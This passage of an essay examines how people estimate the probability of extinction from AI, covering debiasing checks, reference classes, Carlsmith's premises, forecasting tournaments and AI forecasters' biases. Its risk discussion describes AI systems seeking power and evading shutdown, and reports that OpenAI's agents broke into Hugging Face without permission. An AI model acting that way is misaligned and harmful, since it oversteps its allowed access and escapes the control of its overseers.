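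People can make a more accurate estimate by answering the same question twice and averaging their answers. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the gain was larger when three weeks had passed. Averaging helps when one guess is too high and the other too low, or when the guesses miss by different amounts for unrelated reasons.

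Asking in two formats helps much less when the answers are far apart. Suppose someone answers 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other, which were the median answers in the public survey for the XPT. The ordinary average of these is 1%. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1 in 39,000. The two averages differ by a factor of nearly 400, and nothing in the answers shows which to use. Comparing AI with a better-understood danger can narrow the range. Anyone who thinks AI is more likely than an asteroid to cause extinction, and accepts Toby Ord's figure for asteroids, has to reject 1 in 30 million. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and someone who gives 5% in every format may have just remembered the number.

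### Considering the opposite

A person can write down their estimate of extinction risk, imagine learning that it was far too high, and list two or three reasons why it might be. They can then repeat this, imagining that the estimate was far too low, before revising it.

The method helps more than a warning about bias. In 1996, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues told participants that a number already in their minds could affect their answers and asked them to guard against it. Their estimates still moved towards the number. Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect of the rigged wheel. People who know about anchoring still can't tell how much a number has shifted their estimates, so they don't know how much to correct.

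Looking for reasons against a suggested number works better. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues took an old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers and asked each what it was worth, after suggesting a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts who heard the higher figure gave higher valuations. When the researchers also asked why the suggested figure might be wrong, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

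Charles Lord and colleagues tested a similar instruction on students with firm views about the death penalty. The students read one study suggesting that it deterred murder and another suggesting that it did not, and they tended to find fault with the study they disliked. They did this less when asked to consider whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made no difference. Someone reading about a shutdown test can likewise ask how they would have judged its methods if the model had behaved the other way.

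Listing counterarguments can backfire if people try to think of too many. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked some participants for two ways a past event could have turned out differently, and others for ten. Those asked for ten thought the actual outcome had been more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding alternatives as a sign that few existed. This suggests keeping the list short. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend listing more dangers than first come to mind before choosing which to work on, but that advice has a different aim, which is to avoid overlooking a danger.

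People can list only the reasons they know. A sceptic who has never heard of instrumental convergence will not list it as a reason for worry, and a worried person who reads only other worried people may produce a weak case for safety. Reading the other side's best argument before making the list would help.

### Training in probability

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In calibration training, people give probabilities for many questions, check the answers and look for a pattern in their errors. Someone who is right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure can learn to say 65%.

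Feedback often helps quickly. In Alpert and Raiffa's research, the share of answers outside the 98% ranges given by a group of Harvard business students fell from 41% to 23% after one round of feedback, still far above the correct 2%. The oil company Shell trained its geologists on old drilling sites without telling them at first what the drilling had found. Before the training, less than 20% of the sites they gave a 40% chance of oil produced any. Afterwards, about 30% of the sites they gave a 30% chance did. Neither result came from a randomised trial, so other causes may have contributed.

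The Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments for US intelligence, ran a stronger test and published the results in 2016. Over four years, its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. The project randomly assigned some of them to a training course of less than an hour. The course taught them to look up how often similar events happen, average independent estimates, revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases.

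The team measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave each outcome and what happened. On the team's scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Forecasters who took the probability course scored 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained forecasters in the four successive years. If a person gives 70% to an event that happens, their score is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. To score 10% better, or 0.162, they would have had to say about 71.5%. That gain is small but impressive for an hour's work, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament.

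The volunteers were not typical of the public. In the last two years, about two thirds had some postgraduate education, and the analysis covered only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. More importantly, their questions had answers within months. A person can practise on such questions until the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but tiny probabilities are much harder to check. It would take several hundred forecasts to tell whether someone's 1% was accurate, because on average only one in 100 such events should happen. Testing "one in a million" would take millions of forecasts. Training may stop someone from calling extinction 99% certain on thin evidence, but it can't show whether 0.1% or 10% is nearer the truth.

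### Starting from similar cases

Many forecasters begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one in question. They find out how often the event happened in those cases, then adjust for what is different this time. Trained forecasters in the last Good Judgment tournament could report which lessons they had used, and their forecasts were more accurate when they reported comparing similar cases. However, they chose when to use this method and may have used it mostly on questions with good historical records.

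People place AI in very different reference classes, one of which is new technologies. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe by the paper's definition. This suggests a low starting probability, though not zero, because a short run of safe inventions can't prove that the next will be safe. One standard rule adds an imaginary case to the record, counted as half an extinction and half a survival. After n real cases without an extinction, the probability that the next case causes one is 0.5/(n + 1).

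Doubters sometimes use predicted apocalypses as the reference class instead, since every prophecy of the end of the world that has come due has failed. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 essay, rejects this class because most of the prophets were religious zealots, cranks or swindlers with no knowledge of the science. It proposes a class of cases in which leading experts warned that their own field might cause human extinction, and the only member it finds besides AI is nuclear weapons. The table applies the same rule to each class, using invented round numbers for the first three counts.

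| Reference class | Past cases, none ending in extinction | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted apocalypses | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| Major inventions | 100 | 0.5% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 10 | 4.5% |
| Experts' warnings about their own field | 1 | 25% |

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest. The 25% figure comes almost entirely from the imaginary case, because one real case provides very little evidence. All four records also share a weakness with humanity's long record of survival, since only survivors can count the cases.

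People who fear AI often choose species displaced by more intelligent ones as their reference class. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected figures for this class, such as the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. The resulting estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.7% and their weighted geometric mean 0.5%, so the choice of average changed the answer thirteenfold. Estimates also vary within the narrower class of earlier human species. Freitas Groff judged that modern humans might have caused the extinction of about one of the other 18 or so, which gives roughly 6%. Someone who thinks modern humans wiped out all of them would get 100%.

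No rule picks the right reference class. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with other 60-year-olds, other smokers and other runners, and these groups have different death rates. An insurer with enough records can look up people who fit all three descriptions, but the more closely a class matches a case, the fewer members it has. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* states that the choice of class can change an estimate dramatically and that a finite amount of data doesn't generally single out one class. *Multitudinous outside views* adds that people need some idea of what counts as similar before they can choose. When they disagree about this, they may play what *The Outside View isn’t magic* calls "reference class tennis", each insisting that a favourite example belongs in the class or that an opponent's doesn't.

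*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that estimates based on past cases are unreliable because AI has no suitable reference class. Reference classes can still help show what an estimate depends on. If someone starts from 0.5% for inventions and ends at 20%, they should be able to say what makes AI forty times more dangerous than other inventions. They might answer that no earlier invention could make its own plans, and then consider how much that matters. Using several classes also discourages people from picking the one that suits them. Freitas Groff combined several in different ways and got starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

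### Breaking the argument into steps

Another way to check an estimate is to list each step that would have to happen, give it a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The table shows Carlsmith's six premises, which all concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
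| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

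The final figure is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which people might survive, through this path alone. Carlsmith thought other paths involving power-seeking AI might add a percentage point or two. In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities can change the result a lot. If each of the first five is a tenth higher, so that 65% becomes 71.5% and 40% becomes 44%, the result is multiplied by 1.1⁵ and rises to about 8%. Raising them by 15% doubles the original result. Few people could say whether they believe something with 40% or 44% confidence. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The method is most useful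 for showing people where they disagree. Two people who give 5% and 30% may find that most of the gap comes from the third premise, and argue about that.

#### Whether many steps force a low answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps tends to give too low an answer, a mistake he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made the same objection to a blogger's estimate of 2.6% for extinction or lasting loss of control. The blogger had multiplied a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down in time and an 80% chance that it can defeat humanity.

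The objection is that people tend to give middling probabilities to claims they are unsure about, so multiplying a longer list of steps gives a smaller result. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, whatever the subject. A list also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Harms mentioned one missing from the blogger's list, an AI that obeys a murderous owner, though the blogger had estimated that risk separately.

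The rest of the objection is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier steps happening. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of five steps towards disaster has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. A person who knows only this will give the first step 50%. If they also give every later step 50%, they will get 3% for all five. But each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control. Once four have happened, the fifth has an almost 80% chance, and the correct answer for all five is 16%.

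Some of Carlsmith's numbers may share a hidden cause of this kind. Reviewers of his report who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises were positive. This is only weak evidence because there were few reviewers, but a general view of how hard the world is to control could easily have influenced all their answers.

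Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended multiplying the probabilities of successive steps after Yudkowsky used one of his estimates as a bad example. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and saw only one realistic route to the outcome. He accepted that it is difficult to imagine the earlier steps properly, but said that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. Carlsmith added that a short argument can hide steps that a long one makes visible, and that some events really do require many things to go a certain way. The blogger also replied that people who forget to multiply make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy.

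Splitting a question can push the answer up as well as down. Harms imagined someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Although that sounds cautious, it implies a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving all hundred years, and so a 63% chance of extinction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the same problem in arguments that list many routes to an outcome. The direction of the error depends on whether the list contains obstacles that must all fail for the outcome to happen or dangers that could each cause it alone.

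#### What the trials show

niplav (2024) looked for evidence that splitting a forecast into steps improves it and found few controlled trials. Most of these involved adding up the parts of a sales trend, for example, instead of multiplying probabilities. One review warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering so many questions tires people out.

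niplav then tested the method on GPT-4, using 100 forecasting questions whose answers became known after the model's training. The model scored −0.206 when it multiplied steps and −0.439 when it answered directly, on a scale where 0 is perfect. niplav had put the chance of the opposite result at 75%. However, the direct version told the model to give a number and nothing else, while the other let it write out its reasoning. The improvement may have come from thinking for longer, as niplav also suspected, and none of the questions resembled human extinction.

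A person who has multiplied the steps still has to decide how far to trust the result. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* considers 11 claims and reaches 42%, up from 37.5% a year earlier. Its final estimate rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, mainly because it changed how it adjusts for other people's opinions. The new method gives 40% of the weight to the paper's own figure and 60% to superforecasters, whose median was 0.88% by 2050, although they were estimating a different event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights, an equally common method, would have given about 5%.

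### Testing for attachment to the status quo

People often prefer things as they are simply because they are used to them. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, about 60% of those with a reliable supply wanted to keep their current service and price, and so did about 58% of those with frequent power cuts. Only about 6% of each group preferred the other group's level of reliability, with the price adjusted to match.

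In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and they should explain why. If they can't, they may simply be attached to the present level. Their main example was human intelligence, where people who oppose raising it rarely want to lower it.

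For AI, the quantity could be the speed of development. Someone who opposes a law to halve it should ask whether doubling it would be good. If both changes seem bad, they need a reason to think the present speed, which resulted from competition between companies and the supply of chips, is close to ideal. They can also imagine that a chip shortage halved the speed years ago and has just ended. If they would want to keep the slower pace, their objection to the law probably comes from habit. Bostrom and Ord called a more elaborate version of this second check the "double reversal test".

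A person can pass the test by giving a good reason to keep the current pace. Changing course has drawbacks, and an untried policy may have unexpected effects. Someone might also argue that going faster leaves too little time for safety research, while going slower would let less careful developers take the lead. They would then have to explain why these dangers balance at today's speed. The test can also raise doubts about people who want a slowdown, if they would oppose slowing any further after that and can't say why the new pace is right.

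The test applies to judgements about whether a change would be good or bad, so a person can use it to check their view of AI policy but not their estimate of the probability of extinction. Bostrom and Ord presented it as a philosophical argument and did not run an experiment to see whether it changes minds.

### Replacing loaded words and comparisons

The last check is to rewrite an argument without its most suggestive words, characters and analogies, and see whether it is still convincing. "The AI wakes up and turns on its makers" might become "a system behaves well in tests, and after release it copies itself to computers that its developer doesn't control". The new sentence describes events whose probability a person can estimate. "AI is just a tool" might become "AI systems do only what their users ask and stop when told to". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked,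 so the rewritten claim is false for at least some current systems.

Carlsmith did this with "intelligence". In a footnote, he said he meant abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and invited readers who disliked the word to substitute that list. He accepted that these abilities don't form a single scale but thought comparisons could still make sense, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. Substituting the list deals with the objection that intelligence has no agreed meaning, but leaves open whether an AI with these abilities could take power.

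A person can check an analogy by writing down the general rule it relies on and looking for cases where the rule fails. The gorilla comparison relies on the rule that a more intelligent species controls the fate of a less intelligent one. But Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. The rule therefore needs at least one more condition, and the person can then ask whether AI meets it.

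Plain wording can also remove something important. Carlsmith contrasted a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. Someone who deletes "try" because it sounds too human loses the point that a planning system could work around each attempt to stop it. They can replace the word with a description of that behaviour. "Malfunction" is no more neutral, because it suggests the machine will simply stop working.

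Nobody appears to have tested whether rewriting arguments in this way changes people's estimates of extinction risk. In the experiments with the fictional assistant Corion, describing AI as autonomous made it seem only slightly more harmful, so removing one such word may make little difference to most readers.

### Why people misuse these checks

People tend to see themselves as less biased than others, and this "bias blind spot" makes them less likely to check their own judgement. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues reported that only one of the 661 American adults they surveyed considered themselves more biased than average. Those with the strongest blind spot also benefited least from training to reduce bias. Richard West and colleagues found that students who did better on tests of thinking ability were, if anything, slightly more prone to the blind spot.

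The blind spot also extends to influences that people know about. Repetition makes a claim seem truer, and Roy-Stang and Davies note that people underestimate this effect, especially on themselves. Someone who has read a hundred posts giving a p(doom) of 20% may believe they weighed each one. Using a check routinely is therefore safer than waiting until a judgement feels biased.

The benefits of training can also fade when people move to a new subject. Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett taught students a statistical rule using examples from either sport or ability tests. At first, the students applied it equally well to both subjects. Two weeks later, they did worse on the subject they had not trained on, though still better than untrained students. More encouragingly, a later study by Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues found that business students who had played a game designed to reduce confirmation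 bias did better on a case study they did not know was connected with the game. But business cases and sports statistics are much closer to each other than either is to human extinction, so someone who has learned to forecast elections should not assume that the skill carries over to extinction risk.

Knowing about biases can make a person's reasoning more one-sided. In a 2006 study, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, looking for flaws, and those who knew most about politics did this the most. Learning a list of biases gives people more ways to find flaws in views they already reject. They might dismiss all optimism about AI as normalcy bias, or every warning as just a good story.

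Applying the same check to both sides makes it harder to favour one. A doubter who splits the case for extinction into six uncertain steps should split the case for safety in the same way. A worried person who asks an optimist to explain why AI would be safe should also write down, before the next test results come out, what evidence would lower their own estimate of the risk and by how much.

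## Forecasting tournaments, structured disagreement and AI advisers as checks

Someone who checks an estimate alone may repeat the mistake that produced it. Other people make different mistakes, so combining their judgements can remove some errors that no individual notices.

### Which errors a group can remove

When many people estimate the same quantity, each estimate may contain an error that everyone shares and another specific to that person. Averaging the estimates tends to cancel the personal errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared error. If the shared error is *b*, the personal errors have a standard deviation of *s*, and *n* people take part, the typical error of the average is √(b² + s²/n). With a shared error of 10 points and a standard deviation of about 20, the typical error is 22 points for one person and 10.2 for the average of 100 people,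 and adding more people would not bring it below 10.

Many framing biases are shared. People who answer in percentages, read the same list of earlier estimates or grew up with the same films may all err in the same direction. A group helps most when its members know different things and form their first opinions separately.

Discussion can correct even a shared error if one person spots it and can prove it to the rest. In the Californian repeat of the Linda experiment, letting paid students consult two others cut the rate of conjunction errors from 33% to 10%. A student who notices that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller can convince the other two in one sentence. Nobody has such a short proof about extinction from AI, so discussion may do much less to correct mistakes about it.

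### How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked

The XPT brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. They worked in four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down the reasons.
2. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade one another.
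4. Each team read a summary of another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

The organisers offered money for arguments that persuaded others, accurate short-range forecasts and correct predictions of other participants' answers. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. With eight billion people alive, that requires the death of 99.99994% of them. A forecaster who loosely imagined the death of "nearly everyone" could easily have given too high a figure.

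The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's published median forecasts for 2100. The figures for AI in the expert column come only from the AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth. Ratios of medians are rough, but these suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about how likely such a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

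Doubt that the technology would arrive does not fully explain the superforecasters' low estimates. When the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median forecast for extinction from AI rose only to 1%. The two groups also made similar forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030.

#### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters can't be paid for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. If humanity survived, their accuracy scores would barely differ. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect, a forecast of 3% would score 0.0018 and a forecast of 0.38% would score 0.00003.

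The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. If a forecaster has to guess the median answer of another group that is trying hard to be right, and doesn't know what mistakes that group will make, the best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer and expect the group to come close to it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded for matching the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

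Reciprocal scoring can reward people for repeating a shared error when everyone can guess what mistake the others will make. If forecasters expect the usual answer to be 5%, each of them scores best by saying 5%, whatever they believe.

In the XPT, participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates for every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were. The lower estimates may mean that better judges see less danger, but they could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. That assumption works well for anyone whose views are close to the group's median. The most worried participants were far from the median, so they would have predicted others' views badly even if they were right about AI.

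#### Why few minds changed

Morris (2023) reports in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The organisers had expected argument to bring the two groups together.

Participants blamed the format for some of this. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would rather have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look at it more closely. One participant, who had thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes, shifted a little after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist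 who studies causation.

Others described their experience in the discussion of the institute's announcement. One waited more than a week for comments on a forecast, by which time they had forgotten the reasoning behind it, and never felt any connection with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads, and a third wondered whether loyalty to a team had made both sides stubborn.

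Better conversations might not help with these problems if Karger and his co-authors are right that people look for confirming evidence when no result will soon prove them wrong. The institute's next project gave participants much better conditions for changing their minds.

### Bringing the worried and the unworried together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (March 2024), describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected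 them to give more than 10%. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers counted extinction and any collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. An AI taking all power from a large and prosperous human population would not have counted.

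The project lasted eight weeks. The typical sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including some from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

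Each side could state the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group said that aligning AI is difficult and that companies have reasons to be careless. One concerned participant summed up the two sides by writing that extinction and non-extinction both look "conjunctive", meaning that each requires many separate events. Each side thought the other's prediction was unlikely to come true because it depended on so many events.

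Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, including humans, have often driven others to extinction. Both starting points are frames in the wider sense, and eight weeks of careful discussion revealed them without changing them.

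The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence of how far an undecided person would change their view. With only 11 people in each group, one or two different recruits could also have changed the medians.

#### Where the two groups agreed

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

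The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close even on bad outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives much worse. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups were worried but disagreed about timing. That is true of this broad set of outcomes, but the forecasts don't show that the groups would agree about extinction alone over a long enough period.

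The two groups still disagreed about the risk before 2100 when the question allowed for survivors. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, while the sceptics gave 1%.

#### Questions that would change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change someone's estimate of the risk if they did or didn't happen by 2030. The organisers collected forecasts on the most promising ones.

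A good crux is a question that has a reasonable chance of going either way and whose answer would change the estimate a lot. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, must be 20% if Alice is consistent. By the same rule, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. Very low estimates are therefore hard to move with any single question.

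The table shows each group's median answers for some of the events. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates of the risk were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
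| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
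| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The METR question was among the best for bringing the groups together, yet it would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Several surprises at once might change minds more, but the organisers did not ask about that.

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Sceptics would raise their estimates tenfold if superforecasters did, but would not lower them if alignment researchers became less worried. This could reflect loyalty, or a sensible belief that trusted colleagues would change their minds only for good reasons. Economic growth, which people often treat as a sign of how dangerous AI is becoming, made no difference to either group's median estimate.

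Most of these questions remain open until 2030. AI has almost certainly met the mathematics condition, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, and neither group had expected it to change their estimates much. No major powers have declared war on each other, and experts have not agreed on a solution to alignment. The sceptics said a six-month international pause in AI research or a collapse in investment would reassure them slightly, but neither has happened.

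The METR question is the hardest to judge. It requires a finding that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed that AI systems can access other people's computers without permission. METR investigated, but its findings about the agents' motives and cooperation do not meet the question's criteria. A sceptic who gave such a finding only a 1% chance might reasonably raise that figure now, even though the question has not resolved.

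### Following opinion as AI develops

A single tournament shows what people thought at one time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's attempt to track opinion through monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the public. The panel, known as LEAP, began in summer 2025. Its eighth round repeated, for the first time, a question from the opening round about AI's effect on society by 2040.

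The ninth round, in May and June 2026, included AI-caused catastrophes, which the institute again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

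| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even under rapid progress, the panel's forecast for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT for the same kind of catastrophe. This does not show that experts have become less worried, because the panels contain different people and the XPT question did not specify a pace of AI progress. The panel's forecasts are also not estimates of extinction risk.

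Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless, since they were the most pessimistic group about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

LEAP also shows how easily a question about other people's opinions can be misunderstood. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But a person who was certain that progress would be moderate could have given the same answer if they expected about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected,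 according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The odds of extinction given by the public in the XPT survey showed how unstable people's estimates of tiny probabilities are. Morris explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. Asking the question therefore changes the judgement the researcher is trying to measure.

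This affects policy as well as surveys. If forecasters can't tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, a government given the lower figure can't be sure that the danger isn't a thousand times greater. Some advocates of strict precaution conclude that the government should act on the higher figure.

In 2023, the institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can judge such events consistently, and whether they can judge them accurately in simulated worlds, where researchers know the correct answer. For example, researchers could program a disaster to happen once in every 100,000 runs, show forecasters how the simulation works and compare their estimates with the true rate. The institute was also testing comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of a lightning strike. Researchers could also use simulations to check whether such comparisons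 make answers more accurate or merely anchor them.

One reader suggested asking people first for a broad range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a figure within it. Another idea was to show people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics is attributing four fifths of the biological risk to nature, and may want to reconsider.

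These methods can make answers more consistent. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, Karger said researchers still did not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the XPT's figures might be too high or too low.

### AI systems as advisers

An AI adviser can read more than any human forecaster and answer the same question hundreds of times. On short-range questions, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best people. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points about a year earlier.

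#### Framing effects in models

Accurate forecasts don't show that a system is free of framing biases. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev both original and reworded versions of classic psychological problems. Jev is a model that chooses between options and gives each a probability instead of writing text.

In the original framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability that Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points on average, and people shift in the same direction. In the reworded problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. Correcting Jev's answers to the reworded problem for the usual human bias would have made them worse.

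Jev still chose the safe option almost every time, so the effect was visible only in its probabilities. When people ask about extinction risk, they want a probability.

The contrast was even sharper on the conjunction problem, where Jev was right in all 500 responses to the familiar version and wrong in all 500 responses to a reworded one. It may have learned the familiar problem's answer without learning the rule behind it. Across 30 conjunction problems, it made the error in 54% of 15,000 responses.

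Anchors affected Jev less than they affect people. When a shoplifting case began with an irrelevant dice total of 9 instead of 3, Jev recommended a sentence 0.3 months longer. In the human study that inspired this test, the difference among legal professionals was about 2.5 months.

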